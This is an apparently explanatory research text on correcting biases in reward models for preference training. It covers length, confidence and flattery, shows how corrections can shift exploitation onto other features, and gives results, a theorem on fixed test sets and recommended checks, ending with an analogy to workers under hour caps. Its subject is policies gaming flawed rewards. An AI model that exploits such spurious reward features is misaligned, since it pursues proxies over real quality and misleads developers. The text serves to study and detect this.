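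The regression had a mixed effect on the chosen answers. In a length-adjusted comparison on everyday requests, the corrected choices did better for two reward models and the original choices for two others, all by less than two percentage points. For one reward model, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The method by Fein and colleagues did better. It weakened the correlation within prompts for all five reward models on everyday requests, and the corrected choices won more than half the comparisons for four of them. For the fifth, they won only 46.2%, the worst result in the test. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so an independent comparison would be useful. The test shows that corrections can fail, but it did not measure other misleading features, so it cannot show whether the bias moved to them.

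Few other researchers have looked for such movement. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, counting the two corrections that Lamparth and colleagues retested. Another twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. These twelve include ODIN and the methods by Shen, by Zhao and by Wang and their colleagues. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality. None of the 30 measured how the trained policy's confidence changed.

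### Why a fixed test set is not enough

Developers normally check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in it.

The proof uses a reward that adds quality, length and confidence with equal weights, and a correction that removes length. In the test answers, the three features are unrelated. Four developers differ only in their reference models. They use the same reward model, correction and test answers, so they get identical test results. The table shows what happens to each policy when β is 1.

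| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the last row, the reference model's longer answers are usually better, so rewarding length had been raising quality by accident. This doesn't show up in the test answers because another model wrote them.

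The theorem rules out certainty about the outcome, but useful prediction is still possible. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N selection and 0.61 under PPO. The theorem also assumes that the test answers come from somewhere other than the reference model. A developer who tests on the reference model's own answers can estimate the outcome by weighting each one by e^(r/β), although the estimate becomes unreliable once training favours answers the reference model rarely writes.

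The recommended remedy is for developers to look at the policy by using the corrected reward for best-of-N selection or a short training run, then comparing the results with those of the original reward. They should measure quality together with at least length, confidence and flattery. A second theorem, which follows almost directly from the definitions, shows that this information is enough to tell the outcomes apart.

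Lamparth and colleagues also recommend that developers repeat the comparison with at least two unrelated reference models and report how much the correction changes the spread of the rewards. If quality falls, developers should try weaker versions of the correction. An improvement at half strength would mean that the full correction was too strong, while no improvement at any strength would mean that it removed something useful. Whoever judges quality should not rely on the same criteria as the reward model, or the judge may share its mistakes.

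Even a careful developer can claim only that no substitution occurred among the features they measured. The checks also need a trustworthy measure of quality. One is easy to find for trivia questions but not for advice on a difficult letter, which is why developers use a reward model for such advice.

### Whether workers do the same

A similar shift follows for people if the law caps work at two units but employers can also see who answers emails at midnight. Answering them produces nothing and, like long hours, is half as burdensome for the diligent. The others stop imitating the diligent when the emails impose a burden of 1.5 on them, since 2 + 2 − 2 − 1.5 leaves the same 0.5 they keep without the premium. The same emails impose a burden of 0.75 on a diligent worker, who keeps 2.25. That is less than the 2.75 in the original rat race, because the extra hours there produced something.

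Evidence that workers behave this way after a cap is thin. The review by Daitch and colleagues includes one study in which orthopaedic residents published significantly more research after the 2011 limit on shifts. They may have done so to impress future employers, or they may just have had more time for research, which is useful in itself. In *ACGME Clinical and Educational Work Hour Standards*, teachers of emergency medicine worry that monitoring hours encourages a "clock punching" mentality, but this is an opinion about residents' attitudes, not a measurement of what they do instead. A better test would follow firms through a limit on hours and record whether late emails, publications or other signs of commitment increased, and whether promotions came to depend on them.
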